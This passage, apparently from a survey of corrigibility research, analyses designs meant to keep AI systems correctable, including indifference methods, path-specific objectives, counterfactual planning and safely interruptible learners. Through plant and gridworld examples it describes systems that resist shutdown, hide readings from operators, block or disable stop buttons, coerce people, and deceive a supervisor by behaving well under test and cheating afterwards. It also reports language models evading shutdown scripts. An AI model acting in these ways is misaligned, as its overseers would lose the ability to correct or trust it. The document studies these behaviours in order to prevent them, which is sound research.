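R_N is the task objective, R_S is the corrected objective, and H = 0 is the request to shut down. The policy covers decisions before and after the request. The sum does not include the real probability of a request, so the optimizer gains nothing by changing it. The lottery that made fixed weights fail in the Arbital article also gains the optimizer nothing, because committing to press the button after a losing ticket does not improve the odds of winning in either term.

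### The plant with equal weights

Each term here has a weight of one half. The result depends on what the corrected objective measures. In the table, the designer either keeps counting output after a correction, or awards 5 points if the batch is unfinished when the correction arrives and none if it is complete.

| Mode | Output without correction | Output with correction | Value if output counts in both cases | Points for stopping in time | Value with those points |
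|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Screened | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rush | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Under either measure, Screened scores lower than Open because hiding readings no longer makes corrections rarer in the optimizer's plan. But if output counts in both cases, Rush scores highest. Even when the probability of a correction is fixed, the optimizer can finish the batch early to reduce the output that a correction would lose. It stops pre-empting the correction only when the corrected objective rewards the correction for taking effect.

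The designer doesn't have to match the two objectives as precisely as a fixed payoff requires, because adding 100 points to every corrected run would raise all three values by 50 and leave the ranking unchanged. But the differences between modes after a correction do matter. If haste raised Rush's uncorrected output to 16 units, Rush would be worth 8 and would beat Open even with the points for stopping in time.

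Carey and Everitt handle this with a corrected objective that subtracts a large number k whenever the system fails to shut down. In their proof, k exceeds 2η/P, where η is the size of the best expected task score and P is the chance that a given disobedient policy fails to shut down on request. With η = 10 and a policy that fails once in a hundred requests, k must exceed 2,000. The guarantee also requires that some obedient policy exists and that, for every sufficiently large k, the best policies leave people vigilant and are cautious, meaning that shutting the system down would not leave people worse off than a neutral level.

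Utility indifference requires that the optimizer still be able to obey the correction, whatever task-optimal action it took earlier. Causal indifference requires only that some course of action preserve this ability, because the optimizer has a reason to choose it. In the neglected valve example, an Open run is worth (9.99 + 5)/2 = 7.495 with maintenance and (10 − 1,000)/2 = −495 without it, so the optimizer maintains the valve. For the same reason, it avoids building subagents that would ignore a shutdown.

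The optimizer may prepare too much for correction. Suppose operators correct only one run in 10,000. A working valve then saves about 0.1 units per run on average, but an optimizer that gives corrections a weight of one half would give up all ten units of output for a working valve. A designer can choose a smaller weight, but doing so requires some idea of how often people will need to intervene.

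The vigilance condition is harder to meet because nothing in the objective rewards keeping people informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a causally indifferent system still manipulates its operator.

### A button that almost never fails

The do operator describes an intervention that nobody will carry out in an ordinary run. Jessica Taylor, whom Carey and Everitt credit with causal indifference, showed how a rare physical event could replace that intervention.

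Imagine a three-sided die hidden from the optimizer. With a tiny probability ε it lands on *a*, and a concealed mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability it lands on *b*, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The optimizer scores

q · U_N if the die shows *a*, (1 − q) · U_S if it shows *b*, and 0 otherwise

where q is a weight between 0 and 1. All of its score comes from cases in which pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so it has no reason to do either. Before the button's state is settled, it maximizes the weighted average of the two objectives. Afterwards it can see the button but not the die, and it pursues whichever objective matches what it sees. Until then it has reason to gather resources and put off important decisions, since waiting will tell it which objective counts.

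Taylor identified two problems, both of which arise because the optimizer disregards nearly everything that is likely to happen.

First, the optimizer will accept bad bets. When the die shows *a* or *b*, the state of the button doesn't depend on what people want. Suppose an operator is reaching for the button, and a bookmaker offers to pay the optimizer 4 units if the button stays up, while the optimizer must pay 3 if it goes down. If q is one half and units count equally under both objectives, the optimizer values the bet at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and accepts. In reality the button almost always works, so when the operator presses it, the optimizer almost always loses 3 units.

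The second problem is what people do when the button fails. Suppose the plant's operators respond to a dead button by cutting the power, which limits output to 4 units. When the die blocks the button, they try to correct half the Open runs and a tenth of the Screened ones. Open then yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and Screened yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. Averaging each with the 5 points for stopping in time gives 6 for Open and 6.75 for Screened, so the plant hides its readings again.

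The optimizer chooses Screened whenever a power cut leaves less than 7.75 units, the same threshold as for an ordinary correction in the original plant. The power switch is in effect a second correction channel, and it has no exemption. Armstrong's explosives faced the same objection. One could tell the operators to leave the power on if the button fails, but it is hard to recommend a safety measure that depends on people doing nothing in that situation.

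### Ignoring one channel at its real odds

The weight q can match the odds of a button press that the optimizer's own behaviour produces, rather than being arbitrary. Chris Olah devised a rule based on this idea, and Taylor helped to formalize it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). The optimizer chooses a probability for each action, and those probabilities determine how often the button gets pressed. It then holds that frequency fixed and checks whether any other choice of actions would score higher. If none would, the choice is optimal. A standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such choice exists, though it may involve randomizing.

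Taylor's example has four actions. The score is the number of paperclips made if nobody presses the button, but if someone does, the system scores for shutting down.

| Action | Does the button get pressed? | Score with the button fixed as unpressed | Score with it fixed as pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
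| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the optimizer destroys the button and makes 9 paperclips, the button stays unpressed, and taking that as fixed, making 10 is better. If it makes 10, people press the button, and taking that as fixed, shutting down at once is better. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so making 10 looks best again.

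The solution is to randomize between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips. If the optimizer makes paperclips with probability p, the button gets pressed with probability p, so paperclips are worth 10(1 − p) and shutting down is worth 10p. These are equal at p = 0.5. The optimizer then neither presses nor destroys the button, which is what Olah and Taylor wanted. But it always scores zero, although it expects 5. When it shuts down, the button is unpressed and it has made no paperclips. When it makes paperclips, people press the button and the paperclips don't count.

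Taylor also considers a ten-step game in which people press the button after the eighth paperclip. Some of the policies Taylor lists as optimal continue making paperclips after the press. Taylor could not find a rule that prevented this and was also reflectively stable, meaning roughly that the optimizer would not want to replace it. But those policies may not be optimal, because they average 5 points, while making paperclips until the press and then shutting down would average 6 at the same odds.

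The chemical plant has a simpler solution. Operators correct half of the Open runs, so the rule gives corrections a weight of one half. Open is stable if stopping in time earns points, but Rush is stable if only output counts, so using the real odds does not remove pre-emption either.

An optimizer that ignores the channel also ignores useful warnings about it. If the operators are walking towards the button, it would help for the plant to start winding down safely. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* asks for a system that reacts to such warnings and limits the damage, but does not try to influence the button. The commenter reports that Taylor knew of a version that does this, but it is not reflectively consistent.

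### Path-specific objectives

A longer task gives the optimizer many chances to influence people, and it might influence more than the correction. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to several steps and to any *delicate* part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a suitable reward for and that deliberate action can easily harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. For a correction channel, the delicate part could be the correction itself or what the operators believe about the plant.

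The method scores each action as if the delicate variable took the value it would have had under a default action, while everything else responded normally to the action being scored. In the causal diagram, this deletes the arrows into the delicate variable from the agent's actions and from the parts of the world those actions affect. That leaves no directed path from the actions to the delicate variable, so the agent has no control incentive on it.

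The designer must decide where the default values come from. Farquhar and colleagues give three options:

- The designer simulates a trusted policy and records how the delicate variable develops under it, which is the most principled option but needs a good simulator.
- A rule predicts how the variable tends to change by itself.
- The variable stays at its present value, which is reasonable if little change is likely.

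The default values must not depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly. The designer generally cannot learn path-specific effects over more than one step from experiments alone, and so also needs a simulation or further assumptions about the causes involved.

The default can determine whether the plant pre-empts corrections. Suppose output counts in both cases. If the default is Open, with a correction rate of one half, Rush is worth 8 and Open is worth 6. If the default is Screened, with a rate of one tenth, Open is worth 9.2 and beats Rush. Rush and Open are worth the same at a rate of one quarter. A default with few corrections makes rushing unattractive, but it also gives the optimizer less reason to prepare for a correction.

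A small experiment shows the intended behaviour. An agent earns points for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts, 1 point by a long route or 10 by a short one. A person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it has no reason to push and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short route. It can therefore respond to the delicate variable, here the person's position, without using it as a means to earn more points.

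The second experiment, in which neural networks recommended articles to simulated users, is less reassuring. The users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as something the system could legitimately influence. All three kinds of default slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing users the topics they already liked.

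The remaining drift is a side effect, so removing the incentive does not stop it. One example of harm can show that a variable is vulnerable to side effects, but nobody yet has a general way to prove that a variable is safe from them.

### Leaving the button out of the plan

Another approach removes the correction's effect from the optimizer's model. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the *learning world*, where the system acts and gathers data, from the *planning world*, a model it uses to choose actions. Pressing the stop button in the learning world makes the system do nothing from then on, but the planning world is deliberately designed so that people can still press the button and nothing happens.

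For the plant, this leaves only the uncorrected outputs of 10, 9 and 8, so Open is the best choice and Rush has no advantage. Unlike causal indifference with equal weights, the design doesn't need a corrected objective that penalizes haste. But an optimizer whose plans never include a working stop button has no reason to maintain the valve, or to make sure its subagents stop when it does. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping subagents as unsolved.

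Holtman claims only that the design removes the *direct* incentive to control the button, which comes from the button's power to stop the system. An *indirect* incentive can come from the task. Suppose the system earns points for paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone unless people help make them. An accurate model of people may predict that the threat will work better if the system first blocks access to the stop button. The button has no effect in the planning world, but the people there may still behave as if it does, so blocking it could still raise the score by frightening them into making more paperclips.

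The incentive disappears if the people in the planning world always reach the button before the system can block it. Holtman therefore advises operators to watch for attempts to block it. Another safeguard stops the system when its projected score exceeds a set limit. A successful plan for mass coercion might exceed that limit before the system takes the first step. If the projected gain stays below the limit, nothing in the design prevents the attempt. A designer therefore has to ask what people's access to the button affects besides whether the system stops.

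Holtman applies the same approach to a terminal through which people can send improved reward functions. A system that accounts for the terminal's future signal when planning has a strong reason to seize the terminal and enter a function that awards 10^10000 points. Even a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal would make the fight worthwhile. In the safer design, the planning world scores all future steps with the current reward function, so the system gains nothing by entering one that awards more points. Holtman notes that this system behaves exactly like an earlier one whose reward function includes a balancing term, so compensation and altered planning can be two descriptions of the same behaviour.

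The system is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it may still have an incentive to use the terminal's metal for paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and providing scrap nearby that is easier to get. Both conditions must hold in the real world, and the system's model must represent them accurately.

The people in the planning world are a problem here too, because their terminal doesn't work and they may attack the system. The system's plans for dealing with them can affect what it does to real people. If the model is easy enough to read, designers could edit it, perhaps removing some of the people's weapons so that the system would not plan against those weapons. Holtman suggests thinking of the stop button as a weapon hidden from the system in this way. Giving the modelled people stronger weapons instead might discourage the system from starting a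 fight, but Holtman warns that this could make the terminal design more dangerous.

### Where to cut the path

These failures depend on which variable the designer sets from outside. A correction to the plant passes through several:

readings → wish to stop → decision to press → button → output

wish to stop → other measures, such as cutting the power → output

Taylor's die intervenes on the button, but operators who want to stop the run still want to when the button fails, so they cut the power. Intervening on the decision to press has the same weakness, because people who inexplicably fail to press the button may still cut the power. Intervening on the wish to stop the run covers both the button and the power switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* similarly broadens the target by replacing the button with a shutdown request, which people can make by means other than a button.

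One proposal, which its author and a critic debated at length online, uses the objective

U = B_s + V_f

B is 1 if the button gets pressed and the system shuts down, for instance within a minute, and 0 otherwise. V is the task objective. The subscript s means that somebody wants to press the button, and f means that nobody does. To evaluate each case, the system replaces the people in its model with people who have the wishes that case requires, regardless of what it has done to the original people.

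This removes the incentive to prevent resistance, because in the case where output counts, nobody wants to stop the plant by any method. With B worth 5 points, Open returns to (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 and Screened to 7. The system also has a reason to keep the button working, since B requires a press to succeed. But the approach needs a model of people in which the designer can find and replace a wish, which is much more demanding than a model of a button.

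The critic's main objection was that the system could run tests. Suppose it believes that a coin tossed at the start decides whether people want to press. It can frighten them and, if they don't reach for the button, conclude that only V counts and stop preparing for a shutdown. The author replied that people's wish to press should also be able to change at unknown later times. The critic answered that the system would still have reason to provoke people, to learn sooner how the coins had fallen.

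After several versions, the critic arrived at one that seemed to withstand criticism. In this version, the system believes that its behaviour cannot affect how people's desire to stop it changes over time. B counts if that desire ever exceeds a threshold, and V counts otherwise. The critic agreed that such a system would see no benefit in manipulating people's wish to press the button. But the system might still watch people very closely to learn what they want.

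The system would also be acting on a false assumption, so it would again make bad bets. Anyone could win money from it by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it does something alarming. Intervening on people's wish to shut the system down, instead of on the button, covers more of the ways they might stop it. But it also makes the false assumption larger, because the system must disregard an ordinary fact about people that it could learn from almost any other experience with them.

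The two disagreed about whether training could produce such a system. The critic expected a capable learner to work out that people react to what it does, and to notice after deployment that the training conditions no longer held. The author thought that training data that always contradicted this inference would teach the system an exception. Neither offered an experiment. The critic also noted that the system could build a copy without a button, shut itself down and leave the copy to pursue V. The author regarded this as a separate problem, to be solved by limiting the system's overall impact.

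Another option is to keep the system's beliefs accurate but change how it responds to the button. Suppose an action raises the probability of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. The system could switch objectives after only two thirds of presses, which keeps the overall probability of a switch at 1/2. But it would then ignore a third of the presses, and people would be unlikely to call that an exemption.

Armstrong's *stratified indifference* scores the system's real action by the objective people would have chosen if the system had taken a default action, separately for each way the world might be. Suppose people are equally likely to choose objective u or v, and the system holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the system can raise the chosen objective to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5.

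Under the default action, u averages 0.1 and v averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the system expects their average, 0.325. Suppose it can arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. A compensation that conditions on the choice would treat this as a certain win worth 1. Stratified indifference still scores half of the cases by v, because people would have chosen v in those cases under the default. When the ticket wins in those cases, the system now spends the money on u, so v stays at 0.5. The expected value falls from 0.325 to (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, so the system does not influence the choice.

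This approach avoids both the lottery trick and the assumption that the button fails. But the system has little reason to preserve the mechanism people use to choose, because its objective depends only on what they would have chosen under the default. If the default is to do nothing, the system may even ignore a real shutdown signal. For example, operators who stop a plant because its reaction looks dangerous would have had no reason to stop an idle one, so the system would not count their correction. Many of the corrections an overseer most needs are of this kind, since they respond to something the system has done.

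## Choosing a learning algorithm that ignores corrections

Compensation and altered planning both assume that the designer can edit the optimizer's objective or world model. Many systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and adjust their *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation. Such a system can learn to avoid corrections without any concept of a correction or of the people who send it. Whether it does depends largely on how the algorithm assigns value to what happens after each action.

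### Two ways to value a run

Suppose the chemical plant's optimizer starts with no data and keeps a running average of the output from each mode. After enough runs, the averages settle near 6 for Open, 8.3 for Screened and 8 for Rush, so it picks Screened. It has learned only these three averages and has no representation of the operators or their beliefs, yet it hides the readings as reliably as an optimizer that had calculated how hiding them helps.

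Suppose the learner also chooses, during a run, whether to continue or stop, and a correction replaces its choice with stopping. It can then value each run by the best available action, even if a different action followed. Continuing an Open run yields 10 units and stopping it yields 2, so the run is worth 10. Corrected runs teach the learner only that stopping yields 2, so they don't lower that value. A Screened run is worth 9 and a Rush run 8, so the learner chooses Open and leaves its readings visible.

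### Interruptions as imposed actions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) developed this idea into a formal result. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The shutdowns give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. This happens simply because the robot treats people's interventions as part of its task, like the weather.

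Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to temporarily replace the robot's behaviour and leave its observations alone. The robot's records then look as if it had decided to stop by itself. An interruption scheme consists of a rule for when to interrupt, a fixed policy to follow during the interruption, and a number θ between 0 and 1. When the rule calls for an interruption, the robot follows the fixed policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise.

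Interrupting a learner in this way may change the policy it learns, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if this effect fades. Their definition requires that, for any interruption rule and any interruption policy, there is a schedule on which θ rises towards 1 while the learner's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such a learner ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

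A learner that maximizes reward given the interruptions fails this test. Suppose rewards lose half their value with each step of delay. Staying in the first room earns 0.9 per step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Moving to a second room and staying there earns 1 per step, which is worth 2 without interruptions. But people can interrupt the learner in the second room, and an interrupted step earns nothing. If they interrupt it at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The learner that accounts for interruptions therefore stays in the first room, while a safely interruptible one moves.

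Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if operators stop only the strong Open batches, a learner trained on the remaining weak ones prefers Screened, as the compensated optimizer did.

### Four learning rules

Many learning algorithms store an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they update it:

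Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · V(s′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ discounts later rewards. The algorithms differ in how they calculate V(s′), the value of the next situation.

*Q-learning* uses the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ in its update, in effect assuming that its own best action always follows. *Sarsa* uses Q(s′, a′) for the next action. Normally the system executes the action the policy chooses, but an override can replace it with another. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the executed action, while *Virtual Sarsa* uses one drawn from the policy, even if the system executed a different one.

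Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They repaired Sarsa by making the virtual change. They also proved that an idealized learner, which can handle any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, is safely interruptible in a weaker sense that holds on average over time. No computer could run that learner, but the proof shows that great ability does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

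Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover a wider range of overrides. To the standard model of reinforcement learning they add a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the system executes action a in situation s when its policy is π. Since the function can depend on the whole policy, the model includes a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation first, or who inspects the network behind it.

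They distinguish two ways in which a learner might work against overrides. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that steer towards situations where overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies that weaken an override in the present step, for instance by choosing actions that don't trigger it or by having a structure that looks harmless to an inspector. Screened is an example of the first kind.

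| Learning rule | What it counts as following an action | State incentive possible | Policy incentive possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return maximization | The total reward observed | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action executed | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from its own policy | No | No |
| Q-learning | Its best next action | No | No |

Return maximization tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most, as evolution strategies do, so anything that affects the total, including overrides, influences which policies it keeps. The equations that define the final values for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't include the override function P_A. Both therefore converge to the best policy for the same environment without overrides, provided they keep trying every action in every situation. Virtual Sarsa must also eventually choose its highest-valued action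 almost always.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in later steps but ignores them in the present one. In the plant, it values Open at 6 and Screened at 8.3, because the override comes after the choice of mode. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. Langlois and Everitt construct an environment that overrides one action only when the policy chooses it with certainty. That action looks best until the learner settles on it, and then another action looks better.

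### Experiments in small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known test of this behaviour. A robot crosses a warehouse by a narrow corridor, where one square has a 50% chance of interrupting it and keeping it there until the episode ends. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. It can disable the interruption by making a detour to a button.

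The team trained two algorithms for a million steps, each with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly to earn more reward, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

Leike and colleagues explained this by the difference between on-policy algorithms, which evaluate the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms, which can learn about a different one. Langlois and Everitt repeated the test on a slightly altered grid with their four learning rules. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy headed for the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored it. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, so the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict which algorithms ignore the button. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between the two routes during training, which Langlois and Everitt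 attributed to the fixed learning rate.

Their own experiment uses a supervisor who can be fooled. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the learner acts in reality, the supervisor checks what the learner's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner gets −3.

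Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the expected reward that follows from these rules.

| Learning rule | Chooses | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
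| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and completing the task honestly would earn a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in the test and cheating afterwards. Its policy was nine adjustable numbers, one for each of three actions in each of three situations, and its only feedback was the reward each version earned. It learned to deceive a supervisor even though its policy had no way to represent one.

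Q-learning earned the least reward because the supervisor caught it every time. A designer who selects algorithms by their reward is therefore likely to reject the ones that ignore corrections. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is nevertheless among the most preferable of these learners, since its behaviour makes the flaw in the scoring obvious.

### What the learner records

Rainbow passed the off-switch test only after Leike and colleagues changed which action it recorded. When an interruption turned a move to the left into a move up, the algorithm had to record the move up and learn from that. If it had recorded the move to the left, it would have learned to treat the interruption as part of how the warehouse works.

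The same choice reverses the result in the plant. Suppose Q-learning records "continue" for every run in which it chose to continue, including those that operators stopped. Continuing an Open run then appears to yield 10 half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 6, while continuing a Screened run averages 8.3. Q-learning therefore hides the readings, even though its update rule is unchanged.

Robot engineers who use a *safety filter*, a program that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, often deliberately record the action the robot proposed. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), on-policy algorithms must learn from the proposed action, so the filter is in effect part of their environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with a filter that prevents every violation and restricts the robot as little as possible, such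 a learner converges to the best policy that respects the safety limits. Learning this way is useful when the filter prevents collisions and the robot can't tamper with it. When people override the robot, the learner adapts to them too, and may learn to hide information from them.

Ignoring overrides can also be harmful. In a second gridworld, the robot gains 5 points by drinking whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but the drink makes most of its later moves random. A robot trained with Q-learning drinks the whisky because it values the path to the gold as if it would still control every move. In a smaller version of this world, Langlois and Everitt found that the two learning rules that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch. A robot that ignores corrections because it assumes its chosen moves will be carried out will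 also ignore damage to its motors.

A designer can sometimes separate the two cases by recording the executed action after a correction and the proposed action after damage. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky and still leave the off switch alone. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the replacement depends on what the policy would do in the current situation, not on the rest of the policy. The designer must also be able to tell a correction from damage, which again requires a separate input for corrections.

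Even with the right records, Q-learning ignores only overrides. It still learns to influence people when doing so leads to situations where it can get more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that recommends political content. Q-learning consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views were more successful. In this simulation, the algorithm observes how users respond to recommendations but not their opinions.

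This matters for corrections that arrive by an unplanned route. If an operator closes the plant's inlet valve by hand, the learner treats the resulting low output as a situation it is in, not as an action it took, so it has an incentive to avoid the modes that lead there.

### Hidden incentives

The theorems apply to learners that have finished learning, which may require some corrections to fail. If operators stop every strong Open batch, Q-learning never observes that continuing one yields 14 units. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1, so that a correction occasionally fails. The learner then records the 14 units and can calculate that Open is worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10.

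On one of their schedules, the share of corrections that fail after t steps is c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% would fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces the share but slows exploration. Operators who stop strong batches because the vessel might burst are unlikely to accept either value of c. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue the interrupted episode in a simulation, which would avoid the danger if the simulation were accurate.

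Many practical algorithms also depart from the pure update rule by adding up several observed rewards before relying on an estimate, because this speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off in Rainbow. With it on and set to three steps, the robot quickly learned to avoid the whisky. An interruption within those three steps would presumably affect the estimates in the same way, so the feature could partly undo the exemption.

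Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* when some behaviour would raise performance but the learner acts as if it would not. This approach is fragile because Q-learning only hides the incentive to screen the readings. Screening would still gain an extra 2.3 units, and another part of the training process may reveal the incentive.

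In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the present round but loses a full point in the next. The learner is supposed to care only about the present round, so it should defect. In three of five runs, Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its moves mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, so it credits the present move with a reward that came from the previous one.

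Simpler learners passed the test by themselves but often failed once the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only for the present round, but selection favoured those that happened to cooperate.

Something similar could happen to the plant without anyone intending it. Suppose its owners train 50 Q-learners and install the one with the highest average output. If a learner that leaves its readings visible averages 6 units, and one that hides them because of some quirk of its training averages 8.3, the owners will install the one that hides them.

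Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in their tests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, another benefited. This did not work in their simulated news recommender.

The Arbital article *Utility indifference* argues more broadly that Q-learning is easy to interrupt because it cannot represent the possibility of interruption, and that a generally intelligent system probably could. The result also covers only learners that don't reason about or modify their own code. A system that understood that it would achieve less if it were shut down could work out that it had a reason to avoid shutdown, even if the update rule had not trained it to do so.

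A learner that ignores corrections, like a planner whose model leaves out the button, has no reason to maintain the emergency valve or prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, and they think getting it to do so may require a completely different solution.

All these results concern corrections that override actions, but a correction may instead change the objective. Suppose operators who see worrying readings lower the number of points per unit of output. Open runs then earn fewer points, and Q-learning will value Open less because it learns from the points it receives. The theorems do not rule out that it will hide the readings to keep the old scoring.

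### Where language-model training fits

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, mostly using policy gradients, which make the text a model produced more or less likely according to the reward that followed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book, describes all policy-gradient algorithms as maximizing expected return. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) starts from REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient that adjusts the model to increase expected reward, and uses its difficulties to motivate two modern methods, PPO and GRPO. The aim is the same when a model works through many steps with tools. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines it as the expected reward of the whole episode.

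Developers also record actions in a way that treats an override as part of the environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training only on the text the model generated as its actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise recommends excluding from training anything a tool or the environment inserted, since the model had no control over it.

None of these works discusses corrections, so placing their methods in Langlois and Everitt's scheme is an inference. Training treats an operator's message or a blocked command as something the environment did. If it leads to a lower reward, training makes the model's preceding actions less likely, including any that kept the operator informed. Current training therefore appears to belong with return maximization, at least for the adversarial state incentive. It resembles the learner that gets 8.3 for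 Screened and 6 for Open. A2C, which also uses a policy gradient, learned to press the button in the off-switch gridworld.

The adversarial policy incentive is less certain. A policy gradient can learn to avoid actions that trigger an override, but it credits only the actions taken in each episode. In the experiment with the simulated check, it would not directly connect good behaviour in the simulation with the supervisor's leniency in reality. It would probably choose the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa did. Developers could introduce that connection if they then compared finished models by their reward.

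Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE in a small environment that mostly executed whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning averaged −0.46 and REINFORCE −0.54. They report that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they tested and leave the explanation to future work. The difference may matter less for language models, whose training credits the text the model proposed.

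Some of this training is off-policy, but that doesn't help either. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the training text often comes from a separate or delayed process, so it doesn't exactly match the current model. The updates still follow the observed reward and, unlike Q-learning, don't assume that the model will take its best action next.

Developers could set the rewards so that correction does not reduce an episode's reward, but this would again be compensation, which depends on getting the amount right. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews experiments in which some language models evaded a shutdown script. Those experiments tested models that had already been trained, so they cannot show whether the learning rule was responsible.

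## Offering a free refusal, or removing the preference against being stopped

A learner trained on total reward hides the plant's readings because it has no less wasteful way to avoid the losses from corrections. Hudson's corrigibility transformation adds a switch that lets the learner refuse a correction without losing any output. With the switch available, hiding readings or rushing the batch only wastes output. A further step makes the learner prefer not to use the switch.

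*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes instead to train agents that have no preference about when people stop them. Unlike utility indifference, neither design has to match the score after a correction to the score without one.

### A switch that refuses corrections

The transformation replaces the task objective with a new one in four steps.

1. Every action comes in two versions. One refuses any correction that arrives during the action, and the other accepts it.
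2. The optimizer forecasts the long-run task score of the refusing version.
3. Both versions earn that forecast as their score, and the accepting version also earns a small bonus, δ.
4. The optimizer picks the action with the highest score now and gives no weight to the scores it will earn later.

For an action a in situation s, with i = 0 for refusing and i = 1 for accepting, the new score is

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · i

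Here Q(s, a₀) is the total task score the optimizer would expect if it refused corrections now and kept pursuing the task objective. The table applies this to the plant with δ = 1.

| Mode | Expected output if it accepts corrections | Expected output if it refuses them | New score for refusing | New score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Screened | 8.3 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
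| Rush | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Provoke | 2.7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

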